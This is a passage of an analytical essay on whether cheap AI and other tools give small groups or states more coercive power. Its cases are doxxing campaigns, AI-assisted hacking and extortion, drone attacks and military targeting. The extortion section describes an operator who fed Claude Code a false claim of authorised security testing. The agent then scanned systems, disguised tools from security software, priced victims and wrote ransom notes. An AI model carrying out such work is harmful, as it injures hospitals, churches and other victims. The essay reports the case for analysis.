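A gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university on 10 September 2025. Kirk's supporters organised campaigns against people who mocked or celebrated his death online or criticised his views. In the first days, Reuters counted at least 13 people who had been fired or suspended, according to NDTV's *A Warning By Charlie Kirk's Allies With People Losing Jobs*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the count had passed 600 by November.

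Reuters compiled the number from court records, public statements, local news and interviews with two dozen of the people affected. The number includes suspensions and investigations, so fewer than 600 people lost their jobs. It also leaves out anyone whose employer acted without publicity, and Truthout's *Over 600 Were Fired or Punished* says Reuters considered it a large undercount. At least 15 people got into trouble for invoking karma or divine justice.

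The best-documented cases required no AI. People had commented under their own names, so a screenshot was enough to identify them, and searching for their names would often turn up their employers.

Officials played a large part in getting people punished for their posts. Senator Marsha Blackburn posted screenshots of a Facebook comment in which an assistant dean at Middle Tennessee State University said she had "ZERO sympathy" for Kirk, and wrote that the university should remove her. The university removed her, according to OPB's *People are losing jobs due to social media posts about Charlie Kirk* (2025). Three months earlier, Blackburn had introduced a bill to punish people who publish federal officers' names in order to obstruct their work. Other Republican officials threatened to cut public funding to schools and universities unless they dismissed particular critics, according to Reuters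 findings quoted in AlterNet's *Over 600 Americans were punished in 'pro-Trump machinery of retaliation'*.

These threats may help explain why 350 of the cases, well over half, involved teachers, academics and university administrators. A politician can threaten the budget of a state university far more easily than that of a private company. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *First Amendment 'abandoned' as scholars fired over Kirk comments* (2025) blamed direct intervention by politicians for the surge in university cases. But conservatives had been attacking educators for years, so campaigners may have looked there first.

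Reuters counted punishments, not accusations, so its figure cannot be used to estimate how often the campaign accused somebody who had written nothing. Some of the punishments it counted involved disputes about what a post meant. Lauren Vaughn, a kindergarten assistant in South Carolina, posted a quotation in which Kirk defended gun rights, and she added "thoughts and prayers", a phrase that supporters of gun control often use sarcastically. Vaughn, a Christian who has gone on missionary trips, says she meant the prayer sincerely and hoped the quotation would make her friends reconsider gun control. Her employer dismissed her a few days later.

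Government employees who were punished could sue, because the First Amendment restricts public employers but mostly not private ones. Axios' *$2 million and counting paid out in Charlie Kirk settlements* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, knew of 14 such lawsuits in federal courts by May 2026, and that employers had agreed to pay at least $2 million in settlements. GBH's *People fired over Charlie Kirk posts get big payouts* (2026) reports that many of the plaintiffs received six-figure sums but were still coping with the aftermath. Even allowing for cases in state courts, 14 lawsuits is few compared with 600 punishments. Settlements also end cases without a ruling on whether the dismissal was lawful, and the money comes from the employer rather than the people who circulated the screenshot.

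### The map of supposed Tesla owners

In March 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was leading the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, known as DOGE, and opponents were attacking Tesla showrooms and charging stations. On 18 March an anonymous group launched Dogequest, a website with a searchable map of supposed Tesla owners. It listed names, home addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, as well as the locations of dealerships.

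Many of the people on the map did not own a Tesla. According to Knutsson (2025), *Tesla doxxing attacks wrongly target nonowners across America*, a consumer column for Fox News, the group had combined vehicle registration records with commercial databases. Some people had sold their cars years before, and others were listed because of a typing error or a phone number that had once belonged to somebody else. Knutsson gives no count of the errors and had some reason to stress the danger, since the column recommends paid services that remove personal data. But Grok made similar errors when it drew on commercial databases in Futurism's test. Nobody has reported that AI played any part in the map.

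The operators demanded proof of sale from anyone who wanted to be removed from the map. This was plainly coercion, since owners had to give up their cars to escape exposure. The demand was harder on people who had never owned one, because they had no sale to prove.

Knutsson writes that firebombings, gunshots through showroom windows and threats to families have been linked to doxxing campaigns of this kind, but describes no attacker who used the map. Attackers did not need it to find showrooms, because dealerships advertise their addresses. The map did add the addresses of private homes, but the evidence linking it to attacks is weakest there. The Justice Department and the FBI called the attacks on Tesla domestic terrorism and stepped up their investigations.

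### Borrowed force

Canary Mission and the people who circulated screenshots after Kirk's death chose the targets, but they had no authority to deport anyone or dismiss a teacher. Such groups depend on the state or an employer to impose the penalty.

A group can use an institution's force only if the institution is willing to act for it. The Trump administration had already decided to deport protesters, and Canary Mission gave it names it lacked. Without the website, DHS would probably still have found prominent people such as Khalil and, more slowly, some of the others. The government responds differently when it sympathizes with the people targeted. The volunteers behind the ICE List also publish names, and Republicans in Congress have responded with bills to make that a crime. Federal investigators looked into the makers of the Tesla map.

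An institution that acts on a private list also filters the names and can be held accountable for what it does with them. HSI's analysts discarded more than 95 percent of the names they reviewed. The professors could question Hatch, Watson and Armstrong under oath, and dismissed teachers could sue their schools. These checks did not make the process fair or hold accountable the anonymous people who had compiled the profiles, but they produced a public record and some compensation.

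The Tesla map differs from this pattern because the threat came from strangers, any of whom might act on an address without checking it. No employer or government agency was going to punish people for owning a car. An employer can at least ask an employee about a false accusation, but a family whose address appears on a map cannot know who has read it. Strangers are an unreliable source of force, since nearly everyone who looks at such a map does nothing. That matters less if the aim is to frighten people, because they cannot tell which reader might act.

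Address-finding chatbots could be most useful to strangers, since employers already have their employees' addresses and governments can look up addresses in their own records. The makers of the Tesla map had to gather and match records before anyone could use them, but someone with only a list of names could now ask a chatbot for their addresses. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that people who commented on Kirk's death have received death threats. Nobody has reported that the senders used a chatbot to find them. The December 2025 version of Grok might often have given the senders somebody else's address, as it did for about a third of the names in Futurism's test.

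## Extortion by hackers and attacks by drone

The makers of the Tesla map could publish an address, but a stranger had to decide whether to act on it. A hacker who has copied a hospital's patient records can threaten the hospital directly, and a fighter with an armed drone can attack a police station from a safe distance. Neither needs a crowd, an employer or a sympathetic government. Both kinds of attack have become more common, but AI has contributed far more to hacking than to drone attacks.

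### One operator and at least seventeen victims

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

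The agent scanned thousands of internet-facing systems for weak ones. During break-ins it collected passwords and advised the operator on how to get further into the network. When security software caught the operator's tools, the agent disguised them. It then sorted the stolen files, which included medical records, bank details and a defence contractor's documents, and estimated from the victims' finances how much each could pay. It also wrote the ransom notes, which included the victim's financial figures and threats based on the regulations in its industry. The demands ran from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more, and victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay. The operator threatened to publish the stolen files instead of locking the victim's files and selling the key, as ransomware gangs usually do.

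A gang would have divided this work among several people. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge in an interview excerpted by OODA Loop that one person with such an agent could now do it all. The agent's ability to read the stolen files may have mattered as much as the break-ins. Extortionists have to go through payrolls, contracts and donor lists to learn what a victim most fears, and a church would rarely have been worth several days of a gang's time. The agent also wrote "profit plans" that compared extorting the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing the individuals named in the data.

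The operator probably already had some skill. They had given the agent a file of preferred methods and a false story that they were an authorised security tester, and Klein referred to "a sophisticated actor". The case therefore shows AI making the work easier for somebody who could already do part of it. Anthropic also found people with few technical skills developing ransomware, which it thinks would once have taken them years of training.

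Anthropic is well placed to know what its agent did, because it could examine the activity on the accounts. It knows less about the victims and did not report whether any of them paid.

Cheaper labour also makes smaller victims profitable to extort. Suppose that a break-in takes $20,000 of skilled work and that a small clinic would pay a $30,000 ransom one time in four. The expected ransom is $7,500, less than the cost of the break-in, so a gang leaves the clinic alone. If an AI agent cuts the cost to $1,000, the clinic becomes a profitable target even though its wealth and defences haven't changed. The new victims would be those least able to protect themselves, because smaller organisations cannot afford large security teams or the most talented staff, as Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*.

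### The rise in autumn 2026

Anthropic banned the operator's accounts, which it could do because Claude runs on computers it controls. By the summer of 2026 criminals had an alternative called Artex, an open-source program that uses a language model to carry out a break-in from the first search to the theft of data. Artex is a tool for penetration testing, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weak points. Criminals were abusing it within weeks of its release in July, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News.

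Artex's developer withdrew it in October, but copies and a commercial version kept circulating. By late November researchers had found 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which had first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and professional testers, so not every panel indicates criminal use. Still, the continued spread shows that withdrawing an open tool achieves much less than closing an account.

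In an alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI reported that the program Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. Attackers used Artex to take the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another campaign, they compromised customers of a cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 connected accounts.

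On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The agency said attackers were combining widely available hacking programs with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The programs work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. But the weaknesses they exploit are old, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. The programs are also noisy and so easy to detect, though the agency warned that later versions might be stealthier.

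The NCSC added that these tools give the typical attacker no new capability. This and the FBI's claim can both be right, despite seeming to conflict, because a typical attacker already has the hacking tools that the agents run, while a beginner may have them but not know how to use them.

The sharpest increase in published figures comes from Japan, where companies must report breaches of personal data within three to five days. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, but 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for the whole of September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 to 52. The October figure was about two thirds of the 1,256 reported in the entire previous fiscal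 year. The data exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so the true number is higher.

However, these reports are a poor measure of AI's share. Nippon.com attributes many of the breaches to AI tools but gives no proportion. A single attack on a cloud provider can produce reports from many of its customers, so reports may have risen faster than attacks. The regulator also counts data thefts in which nobody demanded money.

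On 5 December the FBI broadened its warning about Artex to cover "largely automated cyberattacks" in general. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. A Trump administration order requires the term "super intelligence" for AI, according to Anna Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The bureau named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. CISA, the federal agency that helps to defend American networks, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. ThreatRoundup reported that people still chose the targets and supervised the programs.

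Police forces and governments are among the victims, despite having more money and staff than the attackers. Artex was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. But a breach of a government's computers does not stop the government from functioning, and no public account of these attacks describes an agency changing a policy because a hacker demanded it.

### Defenders with the same tools

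Defenders are using similar models. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in early November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Developers had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in a month in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, told a conference that British government staff use leading models to find weaknesses that would once have taken "weeks or months" to uncover (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*).

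Officials launching Horne's report on 3 November had not seen a rise in attacks to match the rise in flaws that vendors were finding. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise. The agency may have learned more in the meantime, but the two statements also concern different things. Vendors were fixing flaws in their own products, while many of the attackers' agents were looking for customers' oversights, such as a forgotten access key, which a software update does not remove.

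Defenders also cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, as NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues. An attacker loses little if an agent makes a mistake on one of a thousand targets, but a hospital whose agent shuts down the wrong server may have to cancel operations. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on.

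The FBI nevertheless advises organisations to let software revoke stolen passwords and isolate affected machines automatically, and to have staff review the action afterwards. A security team that reads its alerts the next morning is too late to stop an intruder who needs less than three hours. The NCSC and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also recommend using AI to harden systems and detect threats, in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

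Attackers and defenders can both expect stronger tools. On 1 December the NCSC announced that two models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, a simulated network with no planted flaw. The agency called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, and urged organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet. Organisations need little AI to follow this advice, but someone has to find the time, and small organisations may have nobody to ask.

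### Drones flown by people

Non-state armed groups now use drones in several wars. Many of the available counts come from Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), an independent conflict monitor. In Colombia, ACLED recorded 38 drone attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian, while the defence ministry counted 61 and 333. The number of affected municipalities rose from 12 to 41, and most of the attacks targeted police, army patrols or rival groups.

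In Mexico, the Jalisco New Generation Cartel uses a dedicated unit of drone operators for surveillance and attacks on rivals. *Rise in Drone Warfare by Non State Actors in 2025* (2025), an outlook by the security consultancy Solace Global, cites Mexican media reports that authorities in Michoacán state dismantled up to eight explosive-carrying drones a day. The cartel figures in the table come from *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) and end in mid-2023.

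The main group using drones in West Africa is Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), an al-Qaeda affiliate that fights the governments of Mali and Burkina Faso. Channel Africa reports ACLED's count of JNIM's strikes. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg-led separatist group in northern Mali, also flies drones. The figure for the FLA comes from Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*. A third group, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), operates mainly in north-eastern Nigeria.

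| Group | Drone attacks recorded |
|---|---|
| Armed groups in Colombia | 38 in 2024, 149 in 2025 |
| Cartels in Mexico | 5 in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022, 260 in the first half of 2023 |
| JNIM | at least 69 from 2023 to early 2026 |
| FLA | 28 in 2024 and 2025 |
| ISWAP | 10 from 2024 to early 2026 |

Such counts depend on what the monitor includes. ACLED also counts more than 100 cases of "drone violence" by JNIM since 2023, which may cover incidents that it does not class as strikes. It attributes 16 drone incidents to ISWAP, six of them scouting flights before ground attacks. ADF Magazine reports that analysts recorded nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents across Africa in 2025, almost triple the number in 2024.

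These counts of attacks do not show how many people drones killed. Associated Press' *What to know about the conflict in Mali* (2026) reports that ACLED recorded 3,435 deaths from militant attacks in the first seven months of 2026, up 35 percent from the same period of 2024. That total covers all weapons, and drones probably account for a small part of it because so few drone attacks are on record.

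Cheap hardware and human pilots explain most of the spread of drone attacks. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the spread in Myanmar to commercial parts, freely available knowledge, networks that share it and improvised workshops. The FLA has released videos of its fighters flying a drone while wearing goggles that show the view from its camera, and it reportedly brought down a Malian army helicopter with such a drone in July 2024. Defense News reported that people linked to Latin American cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, a skill they would not need if software did the flying. Kempkey and colleagues cite that report and conclude that "What has transferred so far is human skill, not AI knowledge." They also point out that drone attacks in Mexico began increasing before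 the report appeared.

AI's share of these attacks therefore appears to be small so far. However, the counts do not record how each drone was steered, so some may have carried software that helps a pilot stay on a target. Such software would help most against jamming, the usual way to stop a cheap drone, because a drone that can finish its flight alone does not need the radio link. Jamming would then protect police and armies less well, and pilots would need less skill.

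### A thousand targets in a day

AI has already changed how the best-equipped state attacks. In the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, the American military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. At their 2025 rate, insurgents across Africa would need about 17 years to carry out 1,000 drone attacks.

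The comparison overstates Maven's contribution, since planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war, and aircraft and missiles did the striking. But the United States already had satellites, bombs and pilots, and was limited by how quickly people could turn a mass of intelligence into a list of places to hit. Software that processes intelligence faster than analysts can removes that limit. JNIM is short of drones, explosives and trained pilots, and a better list of targets would not supply them. Extortionists gained more from AI because their scarcest resource was skilled labour, which a hacking agent supplies.

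Speed leads to errors here, as it does in face search. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Even if 99 percent of the targets were correct, ten would be wrong. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part Claude had played in the strike, if any, The Next Web reported.

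### Power to hurt and power to control

A group with the power to hurt can inflict harm or threaten it. A group has lasting control when people keep obeying it because it can detect and punish disobedience. A drone strike on a police station shows that a group has the power to hurt, but may do nothing to give it lasting control.

The 2025 extortionist fell somewhere in between. A ransom demand is coercion, but it supposedly ends with one payment. The victim cannot check that the thief has deleted the data, and a thief who keeps a copy can demand more. Victims who expect this have less reason to pay the first time. Unlike most victims of violence, they can also refuse, repair their systems and tell their customers. Lohn notes that many scholars consider the effects of cyberattacks small and reversible. That fits locked files that a company can restore from a backup, but not a patient's leaked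 medical history, which no one can make secret again. The patient is hurt whether or not the company pays, and never had a chance to bargain.

Hackers could coerce people for longer by staying inside an essential system, such as a city's water supply, and making repeated demands. The FBI's warning about critical infrastructure is a reason to take this threat seriously, though the campaigns it describes went no further than stealing data. The city could also disconnect and rebuild the system, at great cost, and the police would be looking for the hackers throughout.

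The armed groups with the firmest hold on people owe little of that control to drones. ACLED attributes the growing strength of the jihadist groups in the Sahel to more fighters, varied sources of income, better access to weapons and new technologies, including drones. Their main tactic is to overwhelm a position with squads on motorcycles and in vehicles, and JNIM overran provincial capitals in Burkina Faso this way in 2025. JNIM also puts pressure on governments by cutting off their income. According to ACLED, it kidnapped foreign workers and targeted factories, mines and transport routes, which helped push kidnappings in Mali to a record.

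JNIM and the FLA attacked Bamako, the Malian capital, and at least six other towns simultaneously on 25 April 2026. *Héni Nsaibia on co-ordinated attacks by armed groups across Mali* (Nsaibia, 2026) describes the offensive as the most coordinated there in recent years. An offensive on that scale needs fighters in every town. Drones can help them scout and hit defended positions, but people still have to staff the checkpoints afterwards and decide who may pass.

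Drones can help an armed group keep control it already has. If attacks keep Colombian police inside their stations, the group in the surrounding villages faces less interference and can go on ruling them with rifles and informers. This may be the most important political effect of cheap drones, but a count of attacks would not measure it. Researchers would need to compare police patrols, tax payments or reported extortion in similar municipalities with and without drone attacks, before and after the attacks began.

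States have the same problem with bombs. A government that wants lasting obedience needs police, courts, records and borders, because striking a thousand targets does not make anyone pay taxes or answer a summons. Xenia Pantos suffered no violence but stopped observing immigration agents after a phone call from a man who said he was from DHS and some questions at the border.

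## Whether cheap AI favours small groups or the state

Many writers have argued that the price of weapons helps decide who rules, although bombs do not make people pay taxes or answer a summons. Cheap AI has revived that argument. Some people hope it will let citizens check the state. Others expect it to frighten governments into watching everyone more closely, and some doubt that small groups will catch up with the richest organisations.

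### Simple weapons and complex ones

The best-known version is George Orwell's article *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, ten weeks after Hiroshima. Orwell thought despotism tends to prevail when the most important weapon of an age is expensive or hard to make, because few besides strong states can obtain it. When the weapon is cheap and simple, ordinary people have a chance against their rulers. He therefore considered tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades democratic ones. People could make muskets almost anywhere, which he thought had made the American and French revolutions possible. He expected the atomic bomb to concentrate power further, because only three or four countries could afford to build one.

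It is hard to say whether AI favours small groups or the state, because a leading model is very expensive to train but cheap to use. A company can cut off criminals who rely on its model, as Anthropic did when it closed an extortionist's accounts. A model with open weights favours small groups more, because nobody can take back the copies.

Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". A state may find an answer, such as jamming a drone, or it may use the same weapon on a larger scale. Volunteers and immigration agents both had face search, but the agents also had official records and could photograph people up close.

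Governments' need for soldiers may instead explain the history Orwell described. Rifles armed governments as well as rebels, and a government that fought with rifles needed an enormous army. It may have given ordinary people votes and schools because it needed them to fight, not because they could shoot back. If so, AI could leave citizens weaker by doing the soldiers' work, whereas downloadable models should help citizens if private weapons were what made rulers cautious.

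### Watching the watchers

Cameras can also restrain a government if citizens can see through them. In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of a book from the late 1990s, the science-fiction writer David Brin imagines two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters, and an officer arresting a shoplifter takes care because strangers may be watching.

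Brin argues that no law can keep out cameras that become smaller and cheaper every year. The powerful would have them despite a ban, so a ban would only stop everyone else from looking. He also argues that people in power behave better when others can catch their mistakes, so everyone should be able to look. In 2013 the economist Arnold Kling wrote for Econlib that this differs from the usual libertarian view, because Brin wants the state to be accountable rather than weak.

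Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) named this kind of watching in *Sousveillance*, a word formed from the French for "below" and "to watch". Their best-known example is George Holliday's 1991 video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King. It led to a trial in which the jury did not convict the officers, though a federal jury later convicted two of them. In 2001 Mann and colleagues staged five public performances with wearable cameras in the streets and shops of a Canadian city. When people recorded openly, front-line staff often pushed back, even in places that recorded their customers all day.

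Mann (2016) calls people watching one another co-veillance. Much of what face search and address-finding chatbots do is co-veillance. I-XRAY's makers tried I-XRAY on subway passengers, who held no power that anyone needed to check.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, objects that sharing information equally does not share power equally. A police officer who demands someone's identity card can search databases, open a record or add the name to a watch list, but seeing the officer's card gives the citizen no comparable power. Schneier suggests treating a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them.

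Suppose, using invented numbers, that the value of information is its quantity raised to the power of 1 for a citizen and 3 for an officer. Two units of information are then worth 2 to the citizen and 8 to the officer. If cheap tools double each person's information to four units, it is worth 4 to the citizen and 64 to the officer. The officer's advantage has grown from fourfold to sixteenfold.

Schneier still supports recording officials. In 2005 Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old suspect in a New York shooting, secretly recorded a detective questioning him, and the detective later denied under oath that the questioning had happened. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered seven years instead of fifteen, and a grand jury indicted the detective for perjury. Schneier concludes that openness in government reduces the difference in power and is generally good, while forced openness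 among ordinary people increases it and is generally bad.

Brin replied in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that powerful people gain even more from secrets than from shared information. He adds that citizens can pool their power in organisations, which raises what he calls their common "Schneier exponent". If only the powerful had to be transparent, somebody would have to decide who counts as powerful, and he expects the powerful to control that decision. He compares an open society to a restaurant, where diners rarely eavesdrop because other diners would see them leaning over. If paper screens stood between the tables, people could listen at the slits without getting caught.

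The cases support Brin's point about pooling power. The ACLU, the EFF and the professors' association have contested government surveillance and arrests in ways that few of their clients could have managed alone. But people can pool their power against anyone, as the crowd that pursued a Missouri gun shop owner did.

The restaurant comparison is an argument against the tools that now exist. PimEyes does not tell people that a stranger has searched for their face, and a person who asks a chatbot for an address leaves no trace that the resident can see. Like the paper screens in the comparison, these services let people watch without being seen. Brin's second city would need a rule that anyone who searches for a person becomes visible to that person, and cheap cameras do not create such a rule. They also do not let the public see inside police headquarters. Minnesota names the state and local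 officers who shoot somebody only because its legislators chose to require it.

### Spreading the means of defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *d/acc* (2025) for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. He favours technologies that improve protection over those that improve the ability to do harm, and those that disperse power over those that let a small elite decide for everyone. The defence he has in mind is more like that of democratic Switzerland, or of Zomia, the nearly stateless highlands of South-East Asia, than that of a feudal lord's castle.

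His argument assumes that some technologies help defenders much more than attackers, that people can identify them in advance, and that money and effort can speed their development. He has several plausible examples. Cleaner indoor air protects everybody in a room against infection and is useless as a weapon. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, let people show that they hold a government identity card, or are over 18, without revealing who they are. He also praises X's Community Notes.

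Many AI tools can be used for both attack and defence. Artex, for example, began as a tool for testing defences, but criminals adopted it. A program that works out where a photograph was taken can help document a war crime or lead a stalker to a hotel. The user decides whether such tools attack or defend, and the developer usually cannot control that. Buterin's principle is therefore more useful for choosing between projects at the extremes, such as air filters and automated break-in software, than for the tools in between. Even a good defensive tool may be used too rarely to help. Most of the posts that users asked Grok to check, for example, had no Community Note.

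Another difficulty is that the decentralised half of the idea conflicts with one of Buterin's own proposals. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025) reports that he would make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. He also proposed a global "soft pause" mechanism that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent. Whoever controlled it would hold one of the most centralised powers that anyone has proposed. Buterin could answer that slowing everybody is safer than letting one side hold a weapon, but that depends on whether the people in control could exempt themselves.

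### When governments fear small groups

Other writers accept that AI gives small groups more power but expect this to reduce freedom. In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay series for the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, Samuel Hammond imagines that everyone can suddenly buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People would prefer a world without the glasses, but each person is better off with a pair whatever others do, so everyone gets one. Society can then respond in three ways: people can stop caring about privacy, they can protect themselves with lead underwear and thicker walls, or the government can ban the glasses and inspect everyone's eyewear.

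Hammond thinks governments will be tempted to inspect everyone, because a few dangerous people can change the rules for all. He compares this with peanut allergies. Fewer than 2 percent of Americans have one, but many shared places ban peanuts. After nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, the United States tightened airports and borders and passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. Hammond considers this an over-reaction, and cites an estimate that fear of flying caused about 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year. The controls outlasted the fear, and officials later used some of them against domestic threats.

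Hammond's argument therefore requires that AI let a few people do harm that frightens the public, that governments respond with controls on everyone, and that those controls stay. The threat also has to be the reason governments tighten control, and the American immigration cases cast doubt on that. Agents were wearing masks before volunteers published the lists that officials blame for the masks, and the administration wanted to deport foreign protesters before it turned to Canary Mission. A government may use the fear of small groups to justify what it already wanted to do. Hammond's defenders could reply that the justification still matters, because legislators and judges allow more when officials can point to a real danger.

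The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a more extreme version. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. One example would be a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from ordinary materials. Bostrom argues that civilisation would then almost certainly be devastated unless it left its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, countries cannot reliably solve problems together, and people's motives vary so much that somebody would use the weapon.

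Ordinary policing would fail because it could not stop everyone. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, that is about 8,000 people worldwide, and police who stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss eight. Bostrom therefore considers a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers intervene when they see a weapon under construction. He presents this as a thought experiment and acknowledges that a tyrant could abuse it.

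In 1945, when people worried that a lone lunatic in a laboratory might blow up civilisation, Orwell considered what would have happened if the atomic bomb had been as easy to make as a bicycle. He thought the result might have been barbarism, or the end of the "highly-centralised police State". Bostrom's argument, which concerns almost the same technology, suggests instead that survival might require a police state. They disagree about whether a state could stop enough people in time. A state that could do so would have an overwhelming reason to watch everyone, while one that could not might not last.

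Bostrom's hypothesis is conditional, and none of the tools in the cases comes close to meeting its condition. A false accusation or a leaked medical file can ruin a life, but society survives it and can punish whoever was responsible. Total surveillance is therefore a poor remedy for doxxing, because it would invade everyone's privacy to protect a few people's. The argument for surveillance is stronger for AI that could help someone make a biological weapon.

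### Between a despotic state and an absent one

Hammond also expects the opposite danger, a state that loses control. His second essay, also in *AI and Leviathan*, borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that people are free only where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. The state becomes despotic if society is too weak, and cannot protect anyone if it is too weak itself. Hammond contrasts Switzerland, whose decentralised government works well, with Afghanistan, whose weak state left an opening for the Taliban to provide order.

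Hammond offers historical evidence that technology can enlarge the state. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso found that the American federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and telegraph lines let politicians monitor distant officials. AI should make monitoring cheaper again, but Hammond expects constitutional limits to push its most invasive forms into private hands. The Fifth Amendment protects Americans from having to incriminate themselves, so the police could not force a perfect lie detector on a suspect, but an employer could secretly run one on a video call. He also thinks companies will adopt AI faster than government agencies do, and that liberal governments will become weaker relative to the rest of society.

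In a third essay, Hammond extends this argument to 2045 and imagines a patchwork of private towns. In his scenario, neighbourhoods own drones and link hundreds of doorbell cameras to face recognition by the late 2030s. He calls the essay informed speculation. As a precedent he cites taxis, whose share of trips in markets such as New York fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years as ride-sharing companies took over and brought in private rating systems.

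Canary Mission does not fit this account, because its monitoring aided the state instead of replacing it. When a government and a private group want the same thing, private monitoring can let the state do things that its own rules, budget or limited attention would otherwise have prevented.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) think artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people on all decision-making tasks) could push a country towards either of two dangers. It could lead to a "despotic Leviathan" by improving surveillance and control, or to an "absent Leviathan" if people come to trust AI-equipped private groups more than the government. They trace these effects through individual officials' decisions, the structure of government agencies, and the ways citizens influence the government. Their remedies include privacy-protecting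 technology and meaningful human oversight of automated decisions.

A theory in which cheap AI could make the state either too weak or too harsh is hard to refute, because almost any outcome fits it. It is more useful if it predicts how one failure leads to the other. Hammond describes one such path, warning that governments that see AI as a threat to their sovereignty will be tempted to clamp down in a totalitarian way. On that account, a country could go from a weak state to a harsh one within a few years.

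The corridor also treats society as one side, although in the cases citizens often used their new power against other citizens. Acemoglu and Robinson partly address this with their idea of a "cage of norms". They argue that without an effective state, custom and neighbours can confine people as tightly as any official could. Someone who stays off the internet because a crowd might phone their employer is living in a modern version of that cage. A society can therefore look strong in the corridor's terms while many of its members are less free.

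### Why the richest developers stay ahead

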